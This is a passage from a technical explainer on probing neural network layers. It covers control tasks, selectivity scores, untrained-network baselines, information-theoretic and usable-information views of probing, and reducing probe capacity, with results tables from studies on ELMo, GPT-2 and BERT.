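The two kinds of network differed when Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction and measured how much of the layer's variation the two numbers could explain. In networks of 1,024 units, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation with random weights, 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with weight decay. The probe's score was close to perfect in all three cases, so it could not show whether the property accounted for most of the layer's variation or only a small part of it.

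The simplest check is to run both tasks on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a context network with random weights. The linear part-of-speech probe scored 96.3% on the output, with a selectivity of 20.6 points. Selectivity can therefore exceed 20 points even when the context network has learned nothing, although the word vectors in this case came from a trained model.

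### High accuracy on both tasks

When both accuracies are high, the control shows that the probe could have reached its real accuracy by memorising, but not that it did. The next section covers what we can still conclude from this result.

Both accuracies can also be high because of the nature of the real task. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form (such as "walk" for "walked"), with type-level controls. In English, linear probes predicted the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy.

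Predicting the lexeme is nearly a lookup task. To predict "walk" from "walked", a probe has to recognise the form and output its label, which is also what the control requires. If a layer encodes word identity well, both accuracies will be high, so selectivity near zero is not evidence that the layer lacks lexical information.

### Low accuracy on both tasks

When a probe has low accuracy on both tasks, the layer may not carry the property. The probe may also be too weak to decode the property, or have had too little training data. A bug, such as vectors paired with the wrong labels, is also possible, because nothing in the experiment shows that the probe works at all.

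Sion (2026) encountered several of these problems in *Before the Choice*. Sion gave a language model small puzzles with two branching paths to choose between, and tested whether its activations carried information about the path it did not choose. The probe had to identify a state on that path from six candidates, and was scored as correct only if it was right about both puzzles in a matched pair. Random guessing would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, or 0.028. The probe scored 0.020, as did the best of three probes trained on permuted labels. A simple classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

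The probe was at least partly the cause. Sion later found that it could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. The probe represented each candidate by the average of its tokens' input vectors, without context. When Sion instead used vectors from the places where the model read each candidate in the prompt, the score rose to about 0.69 in the best configuration. The higher score did not settle the original question either, because a probe could now find the answer by identifying the corresponding state on the chosen path and eliminating it.

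For a redesigned experiment, Sion added a positive control, which is a property that a working probe should be able to decode. The probe had to pick which of twelve candidate states the model's chosen action leads to, and the answer appears explicitly in the prompt. Sion set a pass mark of 0.80 in advance, but the probe scored only 0.399. Sion therefore treated the probe's chance-level result for the unchosen path (0.479, where chance is 0.50) as inconclusive.

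As the number of training puzzles grew from about 218 to 421 to 852, accuracy on the positive control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752. After a further extension of the dataset, it reached 0.886 on new puzzles. A researcher who had stopped at 218 puzzles might have concluded that the layer did not encode a fact that the same kind of probe could decode when trained on more data.

After the positive control passed, the probe scored 0.521 for the unchosen path, which was still not detectably better than guessing. This second failure is more informative than the first because too little data or a broken probe is now a less likely explanation. Sion does not conclude that the information is absent, since a probe that can decode one kind of content may be unable to decode another. The best positive control therefore matches the property under study as closely as possible in number of labels, label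 frequencies and amount of training data.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison. Besides the answer position, they probed the vectors that the model feeds back to itself as intermediate "visual" steps. Selectivity there was below 10 points, which they take as consistent with the absence of answer-specific structure. Too little data is a less convincing explanation, even though each probe had only about 153 training examples for vectors of 2,048 numbers, because probes with the same amount of data did much better at the answer position. The intermediate vectors may still carry the answer in a form that takes more examples to learn.

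The property may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a nonlinear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Repeating the experiment with a more flexible probe can test for this. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) describes a similar test for graph classifiers, in which the researchers compare their standard probes with an alternative set. If the alternative probes do clearly better, a low score on the standard ones is due more to the probe than to the data, which is what the researchers concluded for one dataset, Letter-High.

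In networks where Jiang's linear probes did poorly, probes with a hidden layer did slightly worse, scoring 0.525 against the linear probes' 0.560 on one network layer and 0.517 against 0.572 on the next. This makes it less likely that the linear probes did poorly because they were linear. If the more flexible probes had succeeded, Jiang would have needed to rerun the control, because added capacity can also raise both real and control accuracy from low to high.

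### Low real accuracy and high control accuracy

A high control accuracy shows that the probe can learn, that the labels belong to the right vectors, and that the layer lets the probe tell words apart. If real accuracy is still low, the layer may identify words without making the property easy to decode.

The clearest example is an embedding layer, where a language model looks up one fixed vector for each word type before it uses any context. Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs, and the data contain only words such as "run", "walk" and "play", each used as a noun half the time and as a verb the other half. The probe must give the same answer for every token of a given word, so its real accuracy is 50%, which is the floor.

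In the control task, "run" has the same random label everywhere. A probe with enough capacity can learn each word's label and score 100% if every test word also occurs in training. Its selectivity is then −50 points. More capacity would not improve the real accuracy, because the vector does not contain the information needed to tell the two uses of "run" apart.

In ordinary text the contrast is weaker, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe on an embedding layer can therefore reach high real accuracy by looking up each word's usual tag. Low real accuracy with high control accuracy is more likely for properties that depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, such as a word's grammatical head.

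Hewitt and Liang's closest case to low real accuracy with high control accuracy involves dependency edges in the untrained context network. The MLP probe scored 86.5% on the real task with a selectivity of −9.0, so its control accuracy was 95.5%. The real accuracy is not low, but the gap still suggests that the random weights preserved word identity better than they revealed sentence structure.

An easier control could also produce this gap. Comparing several layers on the same two tasks helps test this explanation, because the control is equally easy for all of them. The MLP's selectivity was −9.0 on the untrained network, −1.0 on ELMo's first layer and 1.4 on its second. An easy control can explain why all three numbers are low, but not why the untrained network is so far below the other two.

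Later layers are worth probing too, if they are available. If real accuracy rises in a layer with access to context, the earlier layer probably lacked information that context supplies. If only one layer is available, the researcher can instead build a harder control, for example by adding rules like "attach to the next word".

### Selectivity scores and fixed cut-offs

Selectivity alone is not enough to tell which of the four combinations a result belongs to. A selectivity of 4 points can come from a real accuracy of 97% and a control accuracy of 93%, where the probe may have memorised nearly everything, or from 30% and 26%, where it may have learned almost nothing.

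In Li and Subramani's results for Turkish, lexeme prediction accuracy fell from 0.95 in early layers to 0.25 in late ones, while selectivity stayed close to zero throughout. Real and control accuracy both went from high to low, but a plot of selectivity would have been almost flat.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio instead of a difference for some of their tasks:

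probe error reduction = 1 − (real error / control error)

They applied it to numerical predictions such as city coordinates, but it also works with error rates. With 97% real accuracy and 93% control accuracy, the errors are 3% and 7%, so the reduction is 0.57. With 30% and 26%, it is only 0.05. The ratio separates these two cases well, but it can mislead near the ceiling. If unseen words limit control accuracy to 95.7%, a probe with 97.3% real accuracy that memorised every label it could would still have an error reduction of 0.37. Reporting both accuracies, with the floor and ceiling of each, avoids this problem.

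Fixed cut-offs are unreliable for the same reasons. Mechanistic Validity's online guide *E02 — Linear Probe* lists a selectivity above 0.3 (30 points) as a sign of "genuine structure", whether the control uses random labels or an unrelated variable. The linear probe on ELMo's first layer would fail this test because its selectivity was 26.0 points. On the second layer, the linear probe would pass with 31.4 points, although its real accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%.

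Some tasks limit selectivity so much that no probe can pass. If the most frequent label covers 70% of the examples in both the real and control tasks, any sensible probe should reach at least 70% control accuracy, so selectivity cannot exceed 30 points even with perfect real accuracy. A task with two equally common labels allows up to 50 points, and one with 45 part-of-speech tags allows more than 80.

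The number of labels can also affect how well a probe memorises. Li and Subramani also probed for inflection, meaning grammatical features such as tense and number. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6, far above that for lexemes, although accuracy was high for both in early layers. They acknowledge that the much larger number of lexemes could explain part of the difference. One likely reason is that a linear probe has a separate set of weights for each label. In the control task, each set has to pick out only a few words when there are thousands of lexemes, but a large, arbitrary collection when there are only a handful of inflectional categories. The same kind of probe can then memorise more for lexemes than for inflection, so a single cut-off would not mean the same thing for both.

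A result can also pass the cut-off when the control can't detect memorisation. Liétard and colleagues trained MLP probes to predict whether two countries share a border, using vectors from six language models. Real accuracy was between 0.808 and 0.873, and selectivity was between 0.30 and 0.37, so five of the six models would pass. But the control permuted the labels across pairs of countries, which kept its accuracy near 0.5 however much the probe could memorise. Because individual countries recur in many pairs, a probe could learn in training that Iceland has no land borders and apply this to every new pair that includes Iceland, and the control accuracy would not reveal it.

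## What success on random labels shows about the probe and about the layer

When real and control accuracy are both high, the two scores don't show how the probe reached its real accuracy. How much we can infer from them depends on how much a probe could gain by memorising and how easily it can identify words from the layer.

### Why the real score becomes inconclusive

For a type-level control, the reasoning has four steps:

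1. A random draw assigns the labels to the words, independently of the network's training. No network can have learned the assignment, so no layer encodes it.
2. A probe that predicts these labels correctly on new text must have learned them from its own training examples and stored them in its weights.
3. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can store an arbitrary tag for each word can also store each word's usual tag, which gives it a high real accuracy even if the layer does not mark parts of speech.
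4. The real accuracy would also be high if the layer did mark them, so we cannot tell from the score which explanation is right.

None of these steps implies that the property is absent. Imagine a layer whose vectors have one entry for each word type and one for each part of speech. Each token's vector has a 1 in the entries for its word and its correct tag, and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can score 100% on the real task by using the tag entries and reach the control ceiling by using the word entries. With the 95.7% ceiling from the earlier example, its selectivity is 4.3 points, almost the same as the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe on ELMo, even though the layer marks parts of speech perfectly. Deleting the tag entries would not change the control accuracy, because it depends only on the word entries.

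The third step is only partly right, because some words have more than one part of speech. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tagged the Penn Treebank by giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and were right for 89.9% of tokens. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe reached 97.3% on the same corpus. The comparison is approximate, because the two studies scored different portions of the corpus and treated rare words differently, but memorising one tag per word cannot explain the gap of roughly seven points.

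Those points must come from information about the context. The layer may encode parts of speech, or it may encode the neighbouring words, which would let the probe memorise that "run" is a noun after "a" and a verb after "they". A type-level control does not measure this kind of memorising, because "run" has the same random label whatever comes before it. Computing the lookup accuracy for the real task as well would help show how much memorised words could explain. They could explain all of the real accuracy if it is no higher than the lookup accuracy, but only part of it if it is much higher.

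### Control accuracy on trained and random GPT-2

Control accuracy depends both on the probe and on how easily the probe can identify words from the layer's vectors. How easily it can do this can differ greatly between networks.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this dependence in *Probing via Prompting* because two checks of their method gave opposite results. They probed the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for parts of speech. Besides a linear and an MLP probe, they tried prompting, which uses no separate classifier. They placed 200 vectors before the input text and trained them so that GPT-2 itself predicted the correct tag.

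On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, prompting scored barely better than always guessing the most frequent tag, which suggested that prompting learns very little on its own. But on the trained GPT-2, prompting had the highest control accuracy of the three methods, which suggested that it learns the most. Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random network too.

| GPT-2 weights | Method | Real | Control | Selectivity |
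|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Random | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Random | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The MLP had the same architecture and the same labels to store for both networks, but its control accuracy fell from 69.58 to 45.71 on the random network, probably because words are harder to identify from that network's vectors. Prompting lost nearly all of its control accuracy because it relies on GPT-2's own layers to produce the answer, and random layers are of little use for that.

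The size of the drop may also depend on how much training the probes get. Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, found that probes learn much more slowly from random word vectors than from trained ones, but perform nearly as well with enough examples. With longer training, the gap between the two copies of GPT-2 might have been smaller.

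High control accuracy shows that the probe can memorise labels for words in this layer, which requires it to identify the words and store their labels. Low control accuracy can occur because the probe has little capacity or because the layer makes words hard to tell apart. In either case, the probe can't have gained much from memorising words, so the interpretation of a single experiment doesn't change. The cause matters when a researcher compares layers or networks, since a difference in selectivity may come from how easily the probe can identify words.

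To compare layers or networks fairly, a researcher has to rerun the control on each one. Wang and colleagues did this at every stage of training they studied, and they note that a model's ability to associate words with arbitrary labels may change during training.

### Part-of-speech information in ELMo's two layers

Several studies before 2019 found that probes predict parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first context-sensitive layer than from its second. The first layer might represent parts of speech better, but Hewitt and Liang suggested another explanation. That layer is closer to ELMo's initial word vectors, so a probe may find it easier to identify words there and use them to predict tags.

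They compared the two layers with the untrained context network described earlier. The control accuracies below are the real accuracies minus the selectivities they report.

| Layer | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
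| Untrained context network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's real accuracy falls by 0.6 points from the first layer to the second, and its control accuracy falls by 6.0. Selectivity rises by 5.4 points only because control accuracy falls. We would expect this if words are harder to identify in the second layer, as Hewitt and Liang suggested. But selectivity would also rise if the second layer had lost some information about words and gained none about parts of speech, so the rise does not show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. In the post for Stanford NLP, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question".

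The comparison with the untrained network is more informative. The MLP probe scored 97.0% on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on the untrained network, so its real accuracy alone doesn't show that ELMo learned anything about parts of speech from context. But its control accuracy was 7.3 points lower on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on this layer must rely on something ELMo learned, because word identity is less accessible there. For the MLP, "must" is too strong, since a probe with 88.2% control accuracy can still memorise the tags of most words. The linear probe is better evidence, because it does slightly better on the second layer than on the untrained network even though its control accuracy is 10.5 points lower.

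Replacing trained weights with random ones increased how much probes could memorise from ELMo but reduced it for GPT-2. One difference between the experiments is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues returned to the comparison in *Conditional probing* (2021), with a method that gives the probe the word's identity directly. Researchers usually probe a layer and the input word vectors separately, then subtract the word vectors' score from the layer's. This can underrate the layer. Suppose a layer marks the part of speech only for words that can have more than one. Because such words are fairly rare, the layer would score worse than the word vectors, even though it contains exactly the information they lack.

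Conditional probing compares two probes. One receives the word vector and the layer's vector, and the other receives the word vector and zeros. The difference between their scores shows what the layer adds to the word vector. Hewitt and colleagues scored linear probes by their loss in bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 1, the loss for that word is 0 bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2 bits.

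By ordinary subtraction, ELMo's first layer improved on the word vectors by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. With conditional probing, the improvements were 0.22 and 0.20 bits for 17 coarse tags, and 0.21 and 0.20 for finer tags closer to those Hewitt and Liang used. Giving both probes the word vector removed at least half of the first layer's lead, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was largely right. But the first layer stayed slightly ahead, so the second layer's much higher selectivity did not mean that it added more information about parts of speech.

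For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to its head, the first layer's lead shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. The same method changed the results more for RoBERTa, a later language model with twelve such layers. Most of the part-of-speech information that seemed to fade in its later layers under ordinary subtraction was already in the word vectors.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

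Unlike a random-label control, a random-network baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with an untrained one of the same design. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline to compare recurrent networks trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting the next word. On the Penn Treebank, their MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units reached 96.9% accuracy at part-of-speech tagging from the best layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and 93.7% from the first layer of an untrained network. The untrained network's result is almost four points better than looking up each word's most frequent tag, so the probe must have used some information about context even though the network was untrained.

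The researchers suspected that the untrained network passes on the identities of neighbouring words, and that the probe memorises combinations of words with their tags. Two further experiments supported this. When they trained probes to predict neighbouring words, the untrained networks did better than all of the trained ones. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, accuracy on the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% of a lookup table built from the same data, while the language model's best layer still gave 94.8%. A probe trained on so little data can memorise few combinations, but it can still learn the general pattern if the layer encodes parts of speech.

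Probes can score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, even when training clearly achieved something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes linear probes on a network that builds molecules step by step. On an untrained copy, the probes came within 0.036 of their scores on the trained network for every property tested, and for drug-likeness the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules that can be synthesised. The researchers conclude that these probes are insensitive to what the network learned, so their scores should not count as evidence of learned chemistry.

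In other experiments, probes on an untrained network score close to chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that pass their activations through the same layers several times and learn to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. On an untrained copy, probes for the items along the chain scored within 0.008 of chance at every point tested, so the researchers could attribute the probes' success on the trained networks to the networks' training. An untrained network is a more demanding baseline when more of the answer can be read directly from the input.

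*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this comparison routinely. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT, another language model, predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper proposes a statistical test that compares the trained network's result with results from the same analysis on randomised weights. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise one block of the network at a time to find where the information appeared, or use a partly trained network to find when.

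Higher real accuracy on a trained network than on an untrained one is not conclusive either. Training GPT-2 raised the MLP probe's real accuracy by 46 points, but it also raised the probe's control accuracy by 24. Training had made words easier to identify, which may explain some of the gain in real accuracy. Running both tasks on both networks, as Li and colleagues did, reveals this.

### The case for using the best probe

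So far we have treated memorising by the probe as a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it isn't one, and that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the property T and the layer representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

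H(T) is the entropy of the property, the average uncertainty about a word's tag before we see its vector. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after we see the vector. Both are measured in bits. In the English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits, a little less than the 4 bits that 16 equally common tags would give.

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because that would require the true probability of every tag for every vector. But a probe's average loss gives an upper limit:

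loss = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p stands for the true probabilities and q for the probe's. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is never negative. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

Pimentel and colleagues' best English probe on multilingual BERT vectors had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the tags. If a smaller probe had a loss of 0.40 bits, it would show only that they contain at least 3.21 bits. Both would be true, but the first is closer to the actual amount. On this definition, a smaller probe can only give a worse estimate. They call Hewitt and Liang's question, whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task, a "false dichotomy" because a probe can learn to predict tags from vectors only if the vectors contain information about the tags.

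Pimentel and colleagues also point out that if a network never gives two different tokens the same vector, the whole sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. Processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every such network, including an untrained one. It would measure how much information a sentence contains about its words' parts of speech, which is a property of the language, not the network. They accept that, on their definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical".

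As a baseline they propose control functions, which keep the real labels but remove information from the vectors by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed one for its word type, such as a pretrained fastText vector. The gain is the loss on the fixed vectors minus the loss on the original ones, which shows how much the context contributes. For English parts of speech, the gain over fastText was 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The part-of-speech gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels it was positive in all eleven, but never more than about 12% of the entropy.

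In theory the gain can't be negative, because the contextual vectors also identify the word, but in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes did not have enough training data to extract everything the vectors contain. So even with the most powerful probes they could train, the results depended partly on how easy the information was to extract.

They object to control tasks themselves for two reasons. One is that a control task is too simple to resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. A lookup table with no trained parameters can also solve the task as well as any model.

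The control is easier than the real task because it has no ambiguity. A lookup table can reach 95.7% on the control but gets only about 90% on real parts of speech. The table has no trained parameters, but only because it keeps a copy of the training labels. It works purely by memorising, and a control task is meant to show how closely a probe can come to doing the same.

Their other objection is that memorisation is part of knowing a language. People have to learn words one by one, so it seems arbitrary to prefer probes that are bad at memorising. But a probing study needs to establish whether the network or the probe did the memorising. If the network has learned that "dog" is a noun and its layer marks this the same way as for other nouns, a probe can classify "dog" correctly without having seen it in training. If the probe first needs a labelled example of "dog", it may have learned the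 tag from the corpus annotations instead.

Pimentel and colleagues also read Hewitt and Liang's examples differently. The MLP probes that mistook "Systems" for a plural proper noun were still more accurate overall than the linear probes, so in their view relying on the MLP will mislead a researcher less often. They take the ELMo comparison as another reason for more powerful probes, since a weak probe may miss information that is present. These are good reasons to use a powerful probe for finding out whether the information is there, but they don't help a researcher who wants to know what the layer has made easy to use.

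### Control tasks and control functions compared

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between encoding and learning with the same mathematics. Combining the two equations for mutual information and loss gives

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is fixed for a given set of labels, so the loss can be low because the layer contains a lot of information about the property, which makes I(T; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes KL(p ‖ q) small. These are Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. When two probes on the same layer differ in loss, the difference comes entirely from KL(p ‖ q), because I(T; R) is the same for both.

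Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. For this argument, they define selectivity using loss instead of accuracy, as the control loss minus the real loss. They find that selectivity and gain both estimate I(T; R) up to constants, each with an error equal to the difference between two KL terms.

Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. In a type-level control they are not, since anyone who can tell from a vector that the word is "run" can also know its random label. If they were independent, no probe could do better than guessing. We can repeat the derivation without this assumption. If the vectors always identify the word, a perfect probe would have no loss on the control task, so the control loss consists entirely of the KL term, and

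control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − H(T) + KL(control) − KL(real)

This has the same form as their result, because H(T) is a constant. But the two controls correct for different things. The KL term from a control task is large if the probe is bad at memorising random labels, while the one from a control function is large if a probe that sees only the word is bad at predicting the real labels.

Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two methods by training probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, in English, French and Spanish. They ranked the probes by selectivity, measured by accuracy, and by gain, measured by loss. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They consider this strong agreement because switching from accuracy to loss within the same method gave similar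 correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18.

But all of these correlations are low. They show that replacing accuracy with loss reorders the probes about as much as changing both the method and the measure. This doesn't establish that the two methods choose the same probes, and none of the reported correlations compares selectivity and gain when both use loss, which is the case the derivation covers.

### Ease of extraction

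Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged another interpretation of Hewitt and Liang's work, in which a network like BERT makes the information in a sentence easier to extract. They did not know how to define ease of extraction precisely and recommended this as the next problem for research on probing.

Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document in *Conditional probing*. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, because decrypting it does not add information, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Similarly, a code that assigns a unique whole number to every sentence has as much information about any property as BERT's vectors, but hardly any classifier could use it.

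They therefore measure usable information, also called V-information, where V is a chosen family of functions such as all linear probes:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can reach with the vectors, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any can reach without them. The usable information is the difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R). If V contains every possible function, this difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a later layer can have more usable information than an earlier one, as in the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed. Whether parts of speech are linearly decodable is therefore a different question from whether an MLP can decode them.

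Choosing a probe family does not rule out memorising. A linear probe can identify words and store their usual tags, and everything it predicts correctly this way counts as usable information. Conditional probing deals with this by comparing a probe that receives only the word with one that receives both the word and the layer's representation, so that only information beyond the word counts.

Choosing the simplest possible probe doesn't solve the problem either. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared language models with one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 to mark the word type and no information about context. When they penalized the size of a linear probe's weight matrix, the one-hot vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every penalty level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A very simple probe can do little more than look up the word,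 and one-hot vectors make that as easy as possible. A researcher who cared only about simplicity would conclude that these vectors represent parts of speech better than BERT does.

The study instead compares accuracy across a range of probe complexity. It also recommends harder tasks, since looking up each word's tag already gives 86% accuracy on its English part-of-speech data. The difference between the representations was much clearer on full dependency parsing, where the probe predicts the grammatical structure of the sentence. In English, a combined score for accuracy and simplicity was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

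Pimentel and Cotterell, who had both worked on the original mutual-information argument, later proposed Bayesian mutual information, which measures how much the vectors improve a probe's predictions after it has seen a given number of labelled examples. It starts at zero and, with unlimited data, approaches the usable information for that type of probe. With limited data, processing can help, because a network can rearrange the information in a sentence so that a probe needs fewer examples. The vectors can also make predictions worse. With very few English examples, probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted dependency labels worse than the labels' frequencies alone did. A related measure is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

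Under these definitions, we ask what kind of probe and how much data it takes to extract the information from a layer, rather than whether the layer contains it. If a probe reaches 97% accuracy on the real labels only when it can also memorise 93% of random labels, we have learned little about how easy the information is to extract. But if a probe with far fewer weights or training examples also reaches 97% and can no longer memorise the random labels, the layer must have made the property easier to extract than an arbitrary assignment of labels to the same words.

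## Making the probe smaller and penalising its weights

Hewitt and Liang tested whether reducing the capacity of probes on ELMo's first layer could lower their control accuracy without lowering their real accuracy. They limited the rank of linear probes, which makes every decision depend on a few weighted sums of the vector's entries, and gave MLP probes fewer hidden units. They also tried dropout, which deletes random entries of the vectors during training, and weight decay. The next section covers step limits and smaller training sets, which they also tested.

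Each cell below gives real accuracy, then control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang picked the settings in the last column by hand on the same development set used for the scores, so these results may be slightly better than they would be on new data.

| Task | Probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 97.1 / 67.3 | Rank 10: 97.0 / 64.0 |
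| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 10 hidden units: 97.2 / 80.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 | 10 hidden units per layer: 97.2 / 81.7 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 | 90.4 / 73.7 | Weight decay 0.01: 91.0 / 83.1 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 | 93.8 / 93.1 | Weight decay 0.1: 90.5 / 84.3 |
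| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 | 94.7 / 93.5 | 50 hidden units per layer: 92.8 / 89.8 |

### Limiting the rank of a linear probe

A linear probe for 45 tags has a weight matrix A with 45 rows, and each row can use its own direction in ELMo's 1,024-dimensional space. To limit the rank to 10, the researcher replaces A with the product of two smaller matrices and trains both:

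A = LR

R has 10 rows and 1,024 columns, so it reduces the vector to 10 numbers. L has 45 rows and 10 columns, so it turns those 10 numbers into 45 tag scores. Including the offsets, the number of parameters falls from 46,125 to 10,735.

Ten numbers can be enough to predict a real property if words with the same tag have similar vectors. If plural nouns are close together in the layer, for example, one or two weighted sums may separate them from most other words. Words given the same random tag have nothing else in common, so their vectors are scattered. A linear probe can give each tag only one convex region, meaning that if two vectors get the same tag, so does every point on the line between them. There is far less room to draw such regions around scattered words in 10 dimensions than in 1,024.

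With this limit, the part-of-speech probe lost 7.2 points of control accuracy and only 0.2 points of real accuracy, so its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 33.0. Hewitt and Liang's default limit was a rank of 1,000, which has no effect on this probe because a matrix with 45 rows cannot have a rank above 45. The bilinear probe's matrix is much larger, with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. That gives it over a million weights, about as many as an MLP with 1,000 hidden units.

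In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues also reduce the rank more gradually, by penalising the nuclear norm of the weight matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the penalty tends to push the smallest ones to zero first. Pimentel and colleagues warn that a linear probe with few inputs and a large training set is more likely to underfit than to overfit, so any such penalty should lower its test accuracy. The small loss of real accuracy at rank 10 is consistent with this.

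*Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which describes a probing tool called Probe-Ably, uses the nuclear norm for linear probes because the rank of the weight matrix can take only a few values when there are few labels. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe needs only one row of weights, which has a rank of 1, so limiting the rank cannot reduce the probe's capacity. The researcher has to use a penalty or give the probe fewer inputs instead.

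### Using fewer hidden units

An MLP with 10 hidden units also has to base its decisions on 10 numbers. For d inputs, m hidden units and k labels, an MLP with one hidden layer has

parameters = dm + m + mk + k

The four terms are the numbers of weights and offsets in the hidden layer, followed by those in the output layer. With 1,024 inputs and 45 tags, a probe with 1,000 hidden units has 1,070,045 parameters, and one with 10 has 10,745.

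Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the same data as Hewitt and Liang and reported 950,028 word tokens in the training set. English text of this length typically contains tens of thousands of word types. If there are 40,000, the larger MLP has about 27 parameters for each random tag it must memorise, while the smaller MLP has about one for every four tags. The smaller MLP still has over 200 parameters per part of speech for the real task, which is plenty if each part of speech follows a simple pattern.

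Reducing the one-hidden-layer MLP to 10 hidden units lowered its real accuracy by 0.1 points and its control accuracy by 12.2 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLP probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. The small probe still scored 80.6% on random labels. One likely reason is that a few thousand common words make up most of any English text, so a probe can score well without memorising the labels of rare words.

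The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a probe memorises:

| Part-of-speech probe | Parameters | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,735 | 64.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,745 | 80.6 |
| Linear, full rank | 46,125 | 71.2 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,045 | 92.8 |

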